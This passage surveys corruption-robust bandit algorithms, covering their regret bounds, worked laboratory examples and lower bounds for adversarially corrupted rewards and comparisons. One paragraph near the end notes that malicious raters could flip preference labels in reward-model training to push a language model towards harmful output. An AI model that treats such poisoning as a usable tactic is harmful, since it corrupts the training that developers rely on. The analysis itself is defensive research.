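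This comparison shows how the formulas scale, but it isn't very informative about clean regret. If the laboratory loses at most √(K/T) per round, its total loss is at most √(KT), even if it always uses a bad recipe. BARBAR's advantage matters when the gaps are larger. With ten recipes, nine of them 0.1 below the best, S is 90. Ignoring logarithms, each unit of corruption then adds about 10 to BARBAR's bound and about 900 to the multi-layer bound. Over a million tests, the laboratory could lose up to 100,000 if it always used a bad recipe.

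### Tsallis-INF and the self-bounding argument

Tsallis-INF, the algorithm with which Zimmert and Seldin matched the best rates for both stochastic and adversarial rewards, also does well in between, when most of the rewards are honest. It has no epochs and eliminates nothing. It works with losses, which are one minus the rewards, and keeps an estimated total loss L̂ᵢ for each arm. In round t it plays arm i with probability

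wᵢ = 4/(ηₜ(L̂ᵢ − x))²

The number x makes the probabilities add up to 1, and a few steps of Newton's method will find it. The learning rate ηₜ falls in proportion to 1/√t. This rule maximises (4/ηₜ)·Σ√wᵢ minus the estimated loss. The first term is larger when the probabilities are more even. The name comes from Tsallis entropy, a family of measures of spread that includes the sum of square roots.

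After each round, the learner divides the observed loss by the probability of the arm it played, as EXP3 does, and adds the result to that arm's total. Zimmert and Seldin also use a lower-variance version which, except for arms with a very small probability, subtracts ½ from the loss before dividing and adds it back afterwards.

On clean data, a bad arm's total loss exceeds the best arm's by about Δt after t rounds. With ηₜ = 2/√t, the rule gives the bad arm a probability of roughly 1/(Δ²t). A recipe with a gap of 0.1 has about a 1% chance of selection at round 10,000 and a 0.01% chance at round one million. Over T rounds, the learner tests the bad arm about log T/Δ² times, the same order as UCB1. More tests would add too much regret, but with fewer the learner would be too likely to settle on the wrong arm.

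A direct proof would have to show that the estimated losses stay close to their true values. This is difficult because dividing by small probabilities makes them very noisy. Zimmert and Seldin get round the problem by combining an upper and a lower bound on the same regret. Let R be the expected regret on observed rewards, and let pₜᵢ be the average probability of playing arm i in round t. Leaving out small terms, the usual analysis for adversarial losses gives

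R ≤ c·Σₜ Σᵢ √(pₜᵢ/t)

for a constant c, where the inner sum skips the best arm. If nothing else restricts the probabilities, the sum is largest when they are all about 1/K, and R is at most of order √(KT).

Mostly honest rewards do restrict them. The clean regret is the sum of Δᵢpₜᵢ over all arms and rounds, and corruption can make the observed regret lower than this by at most 2C∞:

R ≥ Σₜ Σᵢ Δᵢpₜᵢ − 2C∞

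This is the self-bounding inequality. If the learner often played bad arms, its regret would be large, so small regret means that the pₜᵢ are small, which also makes the upper bound smaller.

To combine the two, take any number λ between 0 and 1. The second inequality means that R − Σₜ Σᵢ Δᵢpₜᵢ + 2C∞ is never negative, so adding λ times this quantity to R can only increase it. Applying the upper bound to (1 + λ)R, which is at most 2R, then gives

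R ≤ Σₜ Σᵢ [2c√(pₜᵢ/t) − λΔᵢpₜᵢ] + 2λC∞

The bracket has a positive square-root term and a negative linear one, so it can't exceed c²/(λΔᵢt) for any value of pₜᵢ. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, which leaves

R ≤ c²·S·log T/λ + 2λC∞

If C∞ is small, λ = 1 gives order S log T. If C∞ is larger than S log T, a λ of order √(S log T/C∞) makes the two terms equal, and their sum is of order √(C∞·S·log T). In both cases, the regret is at most of order

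S log T + √(C∞·S·log T)

The learner never has to choose λ, which appears only in the proof, so it doesn't need to know C∞.

The argument requires the best arm to be unique before corruption. The term −λΔᵢpₜᵢ is zero for an arm with no gap, and the analysis can leave only one such arm out of the upper bound. Zimmert and Seldin suspect this is a limitation of the proof. In simulations with one bad arm and a growing number of equally good ones, the ties did no harm.

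### Why the square root is compatible with a linear cost

Lykouris and colleagues show that a loss proportional to C∞ is unavoidable when it is measured on clean rewards. In their example, one recipe yields 1 and the other yields nothing, but the supplier makes both read zero for the first 1,000 tests. Any learner can only guess during those tests, so it picks the worthless recipe about half the time and loses about 500 units of real yield. A loss that grows only with the square root of C∞ therefore seems impossible.

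On observed rewards, however, the learner loses nothing in those 1,000 tests, because both recipes show a reward of zero. Tsallis-INF's bound is for observed rewards, and converting it to clean rewards adds at most 2C∞. The bound's square-root term is never larger than the average of S log T and C∞, so the clean regret is at most of order S log T + C∞. This is linear in C∞, which is unavoidable, but doesn't have BARBAR's factor K.

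Tsallis-INF's improved bound applies to the average over many runs and assumes a single best arm, whereas the guarantees for multi-layer elimination and BARBAR hold with high probability in each run. Lykouris and colleagues prove that an algorithm with logarithmic regret on clean data can have observed regret of order C∞ with constant probability. This is consistent with Tsallis-INF's bound because its average observed regret can still be much lower. In other runs, the learner earns more observed reward than the best fixed arm, and these negative regrets offset the large ones.

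### Refinements

*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) keeps the algorithm and tightens the proof. Zimmert and Seldin had maximised the bracket separately for each arm and round, ignoring that the probabilities in a round must add up to 1. Masoudian and Seldin kept enough of this restriction to replace log T in the corruption term with roughly log(KT/(C∞S)). The improvement grows with the corruption, up to a factor of about √(log T/log log T). When C∞ reaches about KT/S, the logarithm has shrunk to a constant and the bound becomes √(KT), the rate for fully adversarial rewards. The earlier analysis needed separate calculations for the corrupted and fully adversarial cases.

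The self-bounding argument also applies to algorithms other than Tsallis-INF. *Adversarially Robust Multi-Armed Bandit Algorithm with Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds* describes a general pattern in which an algorithm with a regret bound of R on clean data has a bound of order R + √(C∞R) under corruption. Reducing R therefore also reduces the term that corruption adds. Three papers by Ito from 2021 contain bounds of this form, as do papers on other decision problems.

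The 2022 paper's algorithm benefits from rewards that vary little. It predicts each arm's loss and adjusts its learning rate according to how wrong the predictions have been. An arm whose losses have variance σ² contributes roughly (4σ²/Δ) log T to the regret, with a minimum of a little over 2 log T. For a recipe with a gap of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is about 2.4 log T for large T, compared with at least 10 log T for Tsallis-INF, and this reduces the corruption term by about half. The algorithm also needs a unique best arm for its logarithmic bound, and its worst-case adversarial rate is higher than √(KT) by a factor of √(log T).

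There is less experimental evidence than theory. Zimmert and Seldin tested algorithms on clean random rewards for up to ten million rounds, with 100 repetitions. The low-variance version of Tsallis-INF performed slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than UCB1 and EXP3. They also tested adversarial environments in which the gaps between arms stayed fixed but the losses of all arms rose and fell together in ever longer phases. UCB1 and Thompson sampling failed in these environments, while Tsallis-INF was almost unaffected. Neither experiment tested a limited corruption budget, and the papers that introduced multi-layer elimination and BARBAR are purely theoretical.

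### Comparing the bounds

Suppose the laboratory has ten recipes, one with an average yield of 0.6 and nine with 0.5, and runs a million tests against a supplier with a budget of 1,000. S is then 90 and log T is 13.8. Always using a bad recipe would give a regret of 100,000. The last column of the table gives the value of each bound for this case, without constant factors.

| Algorithm | Order of the bound on expected regret | Adversary | Scoring | Must know the budget? | Example |
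|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination with wider intervals | S log(KT) + KC | Strong | Either | Yes | 11,500 |
| Multi-layer elimination | S(KC∞ + log T) log(KT) | Weak | Either | No | 14.5 million |
| BARBAR | KC∞ + S log²(KT) | Weak | Either | No | 33,400 |
| Tsallis-INF | S log T + √(C∞S log T) | Weak | Observed | No | 2,400 |
| Tsallis-INF, converted | S log T + √(C∞S log T) + 2C∞ | Weak | Clean | No | 4,400 |
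| Tsallis-INF, bound by Masoudian and Seldin | S log(KT/S²) + √(C∞S log(KT/(C∞S))) | Weak | Observed | No | 1,300 |

For Tsallis-INF, S log T is 90 × 13.8, or about 1,240. Multiplying this by 1,000 and taking the square root gives about 1,115. The bound on observed regret is the sum of these two terms, roughly 2,400, and converting it to clean regret adds 2,000. BARBAR's figure is 10,000 for the corruption plus about 23,400 for the squared logarithm. The multi-layer bound exceeds 100,000, the most the laboratory could lose, so it is uninformative here, as it would be for any budget above about 5.

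With the published constants, Tsallis-INF's bound is about 7,400 on observed rewards and 9,400 on clean ones, still far below 100,000, but BARBAR would lose about 90,000 even without corruption. BARBAR's λ is 1,024 times a logarithm, or about 12,300 if the laboratory accepts a 1% chance of failure. The first epoch therefore tests every recipe about 12,300 times, and the second about 49,000 times. The third would need 196,000 tests of each, more than remain. In these early epochs the minimum gap estimates of ½ and ¼ are well above the true gap of 0.1, so BARBAR can't yet favour the best recipe and would test all ten equally for the whole million rounds. A laboratory could choose a much smaller λ, but the published proof wouldn't cover it.

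## Linear rewards, contexts and corrupted comparisons

The corruption terms in the regret bounds for separate arms grow with the number of arms, K. With 100,000 candidate recipes and a corruption budget C∞ of 1,000, BARBAR's term K·C∞ is 100 million, but a laboratory that runs a million tests can lose at most a million units of yield. A linear model replaces K with d, the number of ingredients, but one false reading can distort the prediction for every recipe.

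### How one reading shifts many predictions

Suppose the laboratory fits least squares with λ = 1 after 100 tests of a sugar-only recipe, (1, 0), and one test of a recipe containing only yeast extract, (0, 1). V is then diagonal, with entries 101 and 2. If the supplier lowers one sugar reading by 0.5, the estimated effect of sugar falls by 0.5/101, or about 0.005. If it lowers the single yeast reading by the same amount, the estimated effect of yeast falls by 0.5/2, or 0.25. This reduces the predicted yield of every recipe that contains yeast. For the untested recipe (0.6, 0.8), the prediction falls by 0.2.

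Changing a reading of recipe a by c changes the prediction for recipe b by c·bᵀV⁻¹a. The uncertainty about a is u(a) = √(aᵀV⁻¹a), which the linear UCB rule multiplies by a constant β to get its allowance. The prediction for b changes by at most |c|·u(a)·u(b), so a false reading can distort predictions most when it comes from a recipe the laboratory knew little about.

An attacker can steer standard linear algorithms as easily as UCB1. *Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (2021) cites a 2020 result by Garcelon and colleagues, in which an attacker makes a linear contextual learner take any action the attacker chooses in almost every round, using total corruption that grows only logarithmically with T.

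A laboratory that knows C could widen its allowance. On clean data, a β of order √d is enough. If every recipe vector has length at most 1, then u(a) is at most 1, and the false readings together move the prediction for b by at most C·u(b). A β of order √d + C therefore covers them. The uncertainties of the chosen recipes add up to at most order √(dT) over the run, so the regret is at most of order d√T + C√(dT).

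With 20 ingredients, a million tests and a budget of 1,000, the second term is about 4.5 million, so the bound is uninformative. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) reports that LinUCB, the standard linear UCB algorithm, has a loss of order C√T, which grows at the same rate in T. Such a guarantee is useful only if the budget C grows more slowly than √T.

The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every false reading may come from a recipe with the maximum uncertainty of 1. A learner can avoid this worst case by planning its tests to explore every direction, or by giving less weight to readings from unexplored directions.

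### Robust phased elimination

*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to plan the tests when the laboratory knows C and has a fixed, finite list of recipes. The adversary knows θ, and it sees both the chosen recipe and the noise before it alters the reading.

The plan relies on an optimal experimental design, which sets each recipe's share of the tests before any results come in. Let ζ(a) be the share for recipe a, and let Γ = Σ ζ(a)aaᵀ. The optimal shares minimise the largest value of aᵀΓ⁻¹a over all recipes on the list. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that this minimum is exactly d, however long the list is. After m tests, the squared uncertainty about any recipe is then at most d/m. Some optimal design uses no more than d(d+1)/2 recipes, or 210 for 20 ingredients, so the laboratory doesn't have to test most of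 the list.

The algorithm works in epochs of increasing length. At the start of each, it computes a nearly optimal design for the surviving recipes and tests each recipe in the design in proportion to its share, subject to a minimum number of tests. It averages each recipe's readings, fits θ to these averages, and drops every recipe whose predicted yield is too far below the highest. It then discards the readings, so corruption in one epoch can't affect later estimates.

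The minimum number of tests limits how far the adversary can shift any one average. The design contains at most m₀ recipes, where m₀ is roughly proportional to d, and each gets at least m/m₀ tests. Even if the adversary spends its whole budget on one recipe, that recipe's average moves by at most C·m₀/m. These errors carry over to the predictions for other recipes through the fit, but the design keeps the amplification to order √d. Corruption therefore adds an error of at most order d^(3/2)·C/m to any prediction.

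Bogunovic and colleagues add this amount to the threshold for dropping a recipe, so the best recipe is kept with high probability. A recipe wrongly kept after one epoch can add regret of at most order d^(3/2)·C/m per test in the next, or d^(3/2)·C over an epoch of order m tests. With about log T epochs, the total regret is at most of order √(dT log K) + d^(3/2)·C·log T, ignoring smaller logarithms.

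The published constants are far too conservative for the laboratory. The algorithm uses an approximate design, which is quick to compute, and sets m₀ to 4d(log log d + 18), which is 1,528 for 20 ingredients. With a budget of 1,000, the threshold then includes an allowance of about 39 million divided by m. Yields differ by at most 1, so the laboratory couldn't rule out any recipe in its million tests.

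Bogunovic and colleagues made some practical changes for their simulations, which had 50 actions in five dimensions, 40,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 150 that the learner didn't know. By the end, robust elimination, LinUCB and Thompson sampling had similar average regret over ten runs, but individual runs differed widely. In the two worst runs, the regret of LinUCB and Thompson sampling was still rising linearly, while that of robust elimination had levelled off. *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* gives an attack that can steer robust elimination too, although the amount of corruption it needs is more sensitive to how long the attacker spends preparing.

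### Contexts that change every round

Elimination depends on testing the same recipes many times. If the molasses changes every morning, the vector describing each recipe changes too, and the laboratory may never see the same vector twice. It then has no fixed list of options to eliminate.

Random variation in the contexts can limit the effect of corruption. Bogunovic and colleagues studied a greedy learner, which always picks the action with the highest predicted reward and never explores on purpose. They assumed that small random variations in the contexts spread the chosen vectors across all directions, so that after t rounds the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least of order λ₀t, for some constant λ₀. Corruption can then move the estimate of θ by at most about C/(λ₀t). Summing over t gives a loss of order C·log T/λ₀, and the learner doesn't need C as an input.

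This result depends implicitly on the dimension d. If the vectors have length at most 1, the eigenvalues of the average of aaᵀ add up to at most 1, so λ₀ can't exceed 1/d. The corruption term is therefore at least of order dC log T, and it is larger if the contexts vary little in some direction.

In a simulation with 25 actions, an attack with a budget of 50 that reversed the sign of rewards made regret grow linearly for 5,000 rounds when the contexts had no random variation. With enough variation, regret had almost stopped growing by the end. Bogunovic and colleagues also used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, offering each simulated user 30 randomly chosen films per round for 20,000 rounds. The greedy learner, LinUCB and Thompson sampling all recovered from attacks with a budget of 150. Bogunovic and colleagues don't claim that these attacks were the strongest possible.

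### Weighting readings by uncertainty

He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, need no assumption about how the contexts vary. They keep the linear UCB rule but fit θ by weighted least squares. The reading in round t gets the weight

wₜ = min{1, α/u(aₜ)}

where α is a threshold and u(aₜ) is the uncertainty about the chosen action just before the test. The same weights enter the matrix, so V = λI + Σ wₛaₛaₛᵀ and θ̂ = V⁻¹Σ wₛaₛyₛ. A reading counts in full if the learner was already fairly sure about the action, and counts for less the more uncertain it was.

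The weight doesn't depend on the reading itself. The method has no test for false readings, so an adversary gains nothing by making them look plausible.

The weights cap the bias from corruption. A reading with corruption cₛ can move the prediction for any action b by at most |cₛ|·wₛ·u(aₛ)·u(b). The weight is defined so that wₛ·u(aₛ) is at most α, and this bound continues to hold because uncertainty only falls as V grows. Summed over all rounds, the bias is at most αC·u(b), compared with C·u(b) for the unweighted method. A β of order √d + αC therefore covers both noise and corruption. He and colleagues set α to about √d/C, which keeps β at order √d, the same as on clean data.

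Small weights slow down learning, which increases the sum of the uncertainties u(aₜ). The regret in each round is at most 2β·u(aₜ). By a standard argument, the logarithm of the determinant of V rises by roughly wₜ·u(aₜ)² per round and can't exceed about d log T, so the sum of wₜ·u(aₜ)² is at most of order d, ignoring logarithms.

In rounds with full weight, this means that the squared uncertainties add up to at most order d, so the uncertainties themselves add up to at most √(dT). In the other rounds wₜ = α/u(aₜ), which makes u(aₜ) equal to wₜ·u(aₜ)²/α. These uncertainties add up to at most d/α, or √d·C. Multiplying both sums by β gives

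regret ≤ order of √d·(√(dT) + √d·C) = d√T + dC

With 20 ingredients and a budget of 1,000, α is about 0.0045. The first test of an ingredient with u = 1 gets this weight, so a reading that is wrong by 0.5 moves the estimated effect by about 0.002, compared with 0.25 under unweighted least squares in the yeast example. But uncorrupted readings get the same small weight. If the laboratory tested only one ingredient, it would need about 100,000 tests before a reading got full weight.

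He and colleagues also prove a bound of order d²/Δ + dC, up to logarithmic factors, for problems where every suboptimal action is at least Δ worse than the best. With Δ = 0.1, the two terms are 4,000 and 20,000. A 2019 algorithm by Li and colleagues had a bound of order d^(2.5)·C/Δ + d⁶/Δ², which is over six billion for the same values.

Earlier methods for changing contexts either multiplied the corruption by √T or were impractical to compute. Wei and colleagues (2022) avoided the factor √T, but their algorithm searches the intersection of exponentially many sets, and its corruption term is d⁴·C∞. The weighted method needs only one weighted regression per round.

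*Corruption-Robust Algorithms with Uncertainty Weighting for Nonlinear Contextual Bandits* (2022) extends the weights to general function classes. The regret bounds still add a separate corruption term to the clean regret, and they nearly match the lower bound in the linear case. The algorithms run efficiently if the weighted regression is easy to solve. The paper also gives the first additive bound of this kind for nonlinear Markov decision processes, where an action also affects the situations the learner faces later.

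### Drawing actions at random

The weighted method chooses its actions by a predictable UCB rule, so its guarantee is no better against a weak adversary than against a strong one. Liu and colleagues therefore return to elimination over a fixed list of actions and draw each action to test at random from the optimal design. Bogunovic and colleagues instead use the design to set how many times each action is tested, so the schedule of tests can still be predictable.

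Let p be the design for an epoch of m rounds and G = Σ p(a)aaᵀ. The learner estimates θ as (mG)⁻¹Σ aₜyₜ. An error of c in one reading of recipe a moves the prediction for recipe b by c·bᵀG⁻¹a/m. For an optimal design, bᵀG⁻¹a can be as large as d, so a strong adversary who corrupts only the most damaging draws can move a prediction by up to dC/m.

A weak adversary must choose its corruption before seeing the learner's action. If it changes rewards by at most c in some round, the expected shift is at most c/m times the average absolute value of bᵀG⁻¹a. That average is at most the root mean square, which equals √(bᵀG⁻¹b) and is at most √d. The total shift is therefore of order √d·C∞/m, apart from random variation that the analysis without corruption already covers.

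After each epoch the learner drops recipes using a threshold that includes 2Z/m, where Z is √d·C∞ for a weak adversary or dC for a strong one. As before, corruption adds at most order Z to the regret per epoch. Up to logarithms, the total regret is of order d√T + √d·C∞ against the weak adversary and d√T + dC against the strong one. The learner must choose Z in advance, so it needs to know the relevant budget.

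Liu and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can match the weak-adversary bound. Every algorithm has a problem on which a strong adversary with budget C causes regret of order dC. Against a deterministic learner, a weak adversary can run the same attack with C∞ equal to C, causing regret of order dC∞. The result applies to the weighted method, and to robust phased elimination if the laboratory runs it on a fixed schedule.

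The table gives each method's corruption term, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for d = 20, T = 1,000,000 and C = C∞ = 1,000. The clean term d√T is 20,000.

| Method | Adversary | Can the list of actions change? | Corruption term | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear UCB with a wider allowance | Strong | Yes | C√(dT) | 4,472,000 |
| Robust phased elimination (Bogunovic and colleagues) | Strong | No | d^(3/2)·C | 89,400 |
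| Uncertainty weighting (He and colleagues) | Strong | Yes | dC | 20,000 |
| Randomised elimination (Liu and colleagues) | Weak | No | √d·C∞ | 4,500 |

Setting C equal to C∞ favours the last row. The dC bound is the better of the two if C is less than about a fifth of C∞. The omitted logarithms also matter, because log T is 13.8 and multiplies the corruption term in both elimination methods.

No known algorithm achieves the √d·C∞ term when contexts change every round. Against a weak adversary, the best known upper bound is still dC∞, from the weighted method, and the best known lower bound is √d·C∞.

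### When the rewards are adversarial too

In all these models, θ stays fixed and only the feedback is corrupted. In an adversarial linear bandit, an opponent chooses a new vector θₜ in every round. If a strong adversary also corrupts the feedback, the learner must handle both a changing θₜ and corrupted feedback.

The usual algorithms estimate rewards by importance weighting, as EXP3 does. The learner draws action j with probability pⱼ, observes y, and estimates the reward of every action i as aᵢᵀG⁻¹aⱼ·y, where G = Σ pₗaₗaₗᵀ. The estimate is correct on average. But if action j has a small probability and points in a direction that no other action covers, the factor multiplying y in the estimate of its own reward, aⱼᵀG⁻¹aⱼ, equals 1/pⱼ.

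Suppose the learner draws such an action with probability 0.001. Over a million rounds, it draws the action about 1,000 times, and each false reading of 1 unit shifts its estimate of the action's total reward by 1,000. A weak adversary has to plan the change before the draw, so it uses a unit of its budget every round whether or not the learner draws the action, and each unit shifts the estimate by only 1 on average. A strong adversary can wait until the learner draws the action, so with a budget of 1,000 it can shift the estimate by a million.

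Against weak adversaries, Liu and colleagues reached order d√T + √d·C∞, the same rate as for fixed θ. Their algorithm gives a bonus to sampled actions that lie in poorly covered directions, to compensate for rewards that the adversary may have hidden. Earlier algorithms recomputed the bonus in each round, and their bounds contained √d·C_sq,∞, which is never smaller than √d·C∞. The new bonus depends on a matrix that never shrinks and covers the worst uncertainty of every round so far, so one large bonus can offset the combined bias of all rounds.

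Against strong adversaries, they obtained a regret bound of √(d³T) + dC. The algorithm redraws any action whose importance weight would be very large, which stops the adversary from exploiting rare draws. To combine this rule with the new bonus, they had to work in a space of about d² dimensions, which multiplies the clean term by √d. For 20 ingredients and a million rounds, the clean term rises from 20,000 to about 89,000.

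Di and Gu remove the extra factor by changing the estimate itself. They assign each action a radius rᵢ of at least 1 and, after a change of coordinates, estimate the reward of action i as

aᵢᵀG⁻¹aⱼ·y/rⱼ, with G = Σ (pₗ/rₗ)aₗaₗᵀ

The divisions by r cancel on average, so the estimate is still correct on clean data. The algorithm chooses radii for which aᵢᵀG⁻¹aᵢ is at most rᵢ² for every action, so aᵢᵀG⁻¹aⱼ is at most rᵢrⱼ, and dividing by rⱼ leaves at most rᵢ. A false reading can therefore shift the estimate for action i by at most rᵢ per unit of corruption, whichever action the learner drew.

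A rarely sampled action can still have a large radius, but no action's radius decreases during the run, so all the corruption together can lower an action's estimated total by at most order C times its final radius. The algorithm gives each action a bonus of this size, so the adversary can't make the best action look too poor to play. The bonuses add regret as the radii grow. Di and Gu keep this added regret to order dC log(dT) by choosing the radii together with the probabilities, using the determinant of a matrix to limit the radii's total growth.

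The regret is of order √(dT log K) + dC for K actions, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the best known rate on clean data plus the extra regret that strong corruption makes unavoidable. But the constants are large. With 20 dimensions, a million rounds and a corruption budget of 1,000, the main corruption term in the theorem is about 2.2 million, which is more than the largest possible regret.

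Di and Gu handle an infinite set of actions by replacing it with a fine grid. Their bound depends on the number of actions only through its logarithm, so the rate becomes d√T + dC, which settles a question that Liu and colleagues had left open. But the algorithm has to update a probability for each grid point, and Di and Gu's upper bound on the number of points is about 10¹²⁶ for 20 dimensions and a million rounds. Liu and colleagues have a polynomial-time version, but its bound is of order d³√T + d^(5/2)·C. Whether an efficient algorithm can achieve d√T + dC is still open.

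Other algorithms aim to do well whether or not θ stays fixed, as Tsallis-INF does for separate arms. Lee and colleagues (2021) gave one for linear bandits, whose regret is of order d² log T/Δ if θ is fixed and d√T if it isn't. Kuroki and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to bandits with contexts. For 20 dimensions and a million rounds, the first rate is smaller only if the gap Δ exceeds about 0.28, ignoring constants.

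When θ is mostly fixed, results of this kind add a term of order √(d² log T·C′/Δ), where C′ is the total amount by which θₜ departs from its usual value, measured by its largest effect on any action. The term has the same square-root form as for Tsallis-INF, but these results cover a narrower kind of corruption because the changes must be linear in the action. An adversary who lowers the readings of one recipe must also change those of similar recipes by corresponding amounts, so the model does not cover a technician who misreports a single flask.

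### Comparisons that raters may flip

Sometimes a learner has no numerical reward. The laboratory might ask a panel which of two fermented drinks tastes better, because people are more consistent at comparing drinks than at scoring them. In a contextual duelling bandit, the learner sees a context, picks two options and observes which one the rater prefers. In the usual model, each option has a linear score, and the probability that the rater prefers the first option is a logistic function of the difference in scores.

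A comparison then acts like a test of aₜ − bₜ, the difference between the two options' feature vectors. Corruption flips an answer, and C is the number of flips. As with a corrupted yield reading, a flip does the most damage when the learner has made few comparisons in a similar direction.

*Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) applies the same uncertainty weights to comparisons. Its algorithm estimates θ by maximum likelihood instead of least squares and gives a comparison less weight when the learner is uncertain about the difference vector. The regret is of order (d√T + dC)/κ, up to logarithms, where κ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible score differences. In the paper's simulations, the algorithm had lower regret than existing duelling algorithms under several kinds of adversarial feedback.

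The factor 1/κ can matter more than the flips. When two options have nearly equal scores, the slope is about ¼, and a small change in θ noticeably changes the chance of each answer. When the scores differ by 4, raters choose the better option 98% of the time and the slope is only about 0.018, so a comparison reveals little about the exact difference. If the model allows differences that large, 1/κ is about 57. With 20 dimensions, a million comparisons and 1,000 flips, this raises each of the two terms from 20,000 to over a million.

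Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, use a different model, in which raters make mistakes but improve with practice. The corruption in round t shrinks in proportion to t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses from a continuous range of options with a concave utility. They prove that regret over T rounds must grow at least as fast as the larger of √T and T^ρ, and give an algorithm that nearly achieves this rate. Total corruption is of order T^ρ, so here too it adds regret in proportion to its size. At ρ = 0.5, the raters' mistakes raise the regret by at most a constant factor.

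Di, He and Gu connect their problem to training language models on human feedback. Developers commonly show raters two responses to the same prompt and fit a reward model to the raters' choices, often with the same logistic function. A malicious rater could flip their choices to push the language model towards harmful output. The duelling theory assumes a linear score over fixed features. A language model's reward model usually learns its features from the data, so flipped choices could distort the features as well.

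## How much corruption any learner can absorb

Every regret bound on clean rewards so far has a term that grows with the corruption budget, and the linear algorithms that withstand a strong adversary have to know that budget in advance. No algorithm could avoid these limitations entirely. The proofs all compare two laboratories that have different best recipes, but where corruption makes the readings identical. The same algorithm therefore makes the same choices in both and does badly in at least one.

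### Two problems that look the same

Suppose recipe A yields Δ more than recipe B in one laboratory and Δ less in another. In each, the supplier lowers every reading of the better recipe by Δ, so all the readings have the same distribution and the algorithm cannot tell which recipe is better. It therefore uses A for the same share of tests in both laboratories. In at least one of them, it uses the worse recipe at least half the time and loses an average of at least Δ/2 per test. The supplier uses at most Δ of its budget C per test, so the budget lasts for at least C/Δ tests and the total loss is at least C/2, whatever the value of Δ. With a budget of 1,000 and a gap of 0.1, the supplier can corrupt the readings this way for at least 10,000 tests, and the algorithm loses at least 500 units of yield.

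This extends the example from Lykouris and colleagues in which both recipes score zero for 1,000 tests. The argument holds even if the laboratory knows C, and however well the algorithm does on clean data. Even a weak adversary can carry out the attack, because the supplier plans the same change in every round and doesn't need to know which recipe comes next.

### One good arm among many

A strong adversary can do more damage when there are many arms, because it uses up its corruption budget only when the learner plays the arm it is hiding. Suppose the laboratory has 20 recipes with no ingredients in common, so testing one gives no information about the others. One recipe yields 1 and the rest yield 0. The supplier has a corruption budget of 1,000 and changes the good recipe's result to 0 whenever the laboratory tests it.

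All 20 recipes look worthless until the laboratory has tested the good one 1,000 times. If the good recipe is equally likely to be any of the 20, there is an even chance that at least ten others reach 1,000 tests before it does. In that case, the laboratory loses at least 10,000 units. Bogunovic and colleagues prove more generally that, with d unrelated arms, any learner can suffer regret of order dC with probability at least ½, even if it knows C. The uncertainty-weighted method for linear bandits matches this rate.

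A weak adversary facing a learner that randomises would have to plan a change of 1 in every round, so its budget would run out after 1,000 rounds.

### When the learner doesn't know the budget

Suppose recipe A yields 0.5 on average in each of two laboratories. In the first, recipe B yields 0.4 and the readings are uncorrupted. In the second, B yields 0.6, but a strong adversary subtracts 0.2 from every reading of it, so both laboratories record the same numbers.

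If the algorithm has regret of at most R on clean data, the honest laboratory tests B at most 10R times, because each test of B adds 0.1 to its regret. The second laboratory sees the same readings, so it also tests B at most 10R times. The supplier alters each of those readings by 0.2, for a total corruption of at most 2R. The second laboratory uses A in all its other tests and loses 0.1 each time, or nearly 100,000 units over a million tests if R is small.

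The gap cancels out here as well, because a smaller gap means more tests of B but a smaller change to each reading. Bogunovic and colleagues prove that a strong adversary with a budget of 2R can force regret proportional to T on any learner that guarantees clean regret of at most R, for any R up to T/16. This result also covers learners that accept higher clean regret to be robust, whereas Liu and Shroff's general attack assumed logarithmic clean regret.

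The better a learner does on clean data, the less corruption it can withstand. With two recipes and a gap of 0.1, a clean regret of log T/Δ is about 138 for a million tests, so a corruption budget of about twice that, 276, is enough to mislead the learner. For 100 million tests, the budget rises only to 368. A learner with clean regret of √T withstands more, with corresponding budgets of 2,000 for a million tests and 20,000 for 100 million. A laboratory that wants to withstand a budget of 50,000 without knowing it in advance must accept clean regret of more than 25,000.

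This also limits the form of a regret bound. Suppose the bound is the clean regret plus some function f(C). If the clean regret is of order √T, regret must reach order T when C is of order √T, so f(C) has to grow at least as fast as C², up to logarithms. If the clean regret is of order log T, regret must reach order T when C is only of order log T, so f(C) has to grow exponentially.

A laboratory that knows the budget avoids the problem because it can work out when to stop doubting its readings. Suppose it knows that C is at most 2,000. If B were as good as A despite its low readings, the supplier must have subtracted at least 0.1 from each one on average. After 20,000 tests of B, plus some more to allow for noise, the total subtracted would have to exceed 2,000, so the laboratory can rule this out. If B really is worse, the laboratory loses 2,000 units on those tests, far more than a learner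 that trusted its readings would lose.

The argument depends on each check causing a large loss. A laboratory that wants to check a bad-looking recipe has to use it and lose the whole gap between that recipe and the best one. *Corruption-Robust Lipschitz Contextual Search* (Zuo, 2023) studies a learner that guesses a number and is told only whether the guess was too high or too low. This learner can check an estimate by guessing close to it, which loses little. In one dimension, it loses only order C log T against a strong adversary, where C is the number of false answers, and it does not need to know C.

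### Why a weak adversary has to pay more

BARBAR and Tsallis-INF adapt to an unknown budget without contradicting this result, because their guarantees are for weak adversaries, who must plan each change before knowing whether the learner will test B. To hide B's advantage for a million tests, a weak adversary would have to plan a change of 0.2 in every round, or 200,000 in total. If C∞ is smaller, the adversary can hide it for only 5C∞ rounds, and the learner's occasional readings of B are correct after that.

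However, because recovery takes time, a learner with logarithmic clean regret can lose order C∞ even on observed rewards. The proof by Lykouris and colleagues starts with an uncorrupted problem in which A is worse than B by Δ. A learner with clean regret of order log T/Δ tests A only about log T/Δ² times. The proof divides the run into stretches, each ending at three times the round number where it began. The number of stretches is also proportional to log T, so at least one of them, from round n to round 3n, contains only a constant number of tests of A on average.

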